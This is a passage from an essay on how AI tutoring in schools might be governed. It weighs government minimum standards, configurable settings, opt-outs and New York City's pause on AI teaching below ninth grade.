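A partial solution, close to what Gutmann recommends, is for the government to set a minimum of accuracy, safety and equal standing for every pupil, and for communities to choose the rest. People will disagree about what belongs in the minimum. If the list is too long, communities have little left to decide, and if it is too short, a local majority can treat its minorities badly. Gutmann's two limits are a good starting point because a community can accept them without giving up its religion or its way of teaching.

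Configurable systems let each school, family or pupil choose their own settings. This works best when a choice affects only one child, as with language or text size, and badly when the choice is about facts. If one family could choose a version of history in which a massacre didn't happen, their child would believe something false, and the class would have no common account to argue about. The company also still decides which options to offer.

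An opt-out protects families who can't accept what everyone else has chosen, but it is a real choice only if the child gets something equally good instead. A pupil who spends every algebra lesson with a photocopied worksheet is worse off because her parents objected. Opt-outs also don't help parents who want to improve the tutor rather than avoid it.

New York City's one-year pause in effect opts out every pupil below high school, about 600,000 children or two-thirds of the city's public school pupils, according to Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. It makes exceptions for assistive technology used by disabled pupils and English learners. Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, argues that blanket bans take early help with reading away from the pupils who need it most. Whether he is right depends on how well the tools work, and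 trials so far have had mixed results. But by making exceptions, New York accepts that a blanket rule can harm some children more than others. A fairer pause would also let a school take part in a proper trial if its parents agreed.

These methods work better together than alone. The minimum should come first and not depend on a local vote. An elected authority can then make the shared choices with a panel that has real powers. Pupils and families can choose settings that affect only themselves, and opt-outs can cover religion and sex. This assumes that the authority can refuse what a supplier offers. Los Angeles may be able to find another search engine if Google insists on AI, but a school with 200 pupils and no technical staff will find that much harder.
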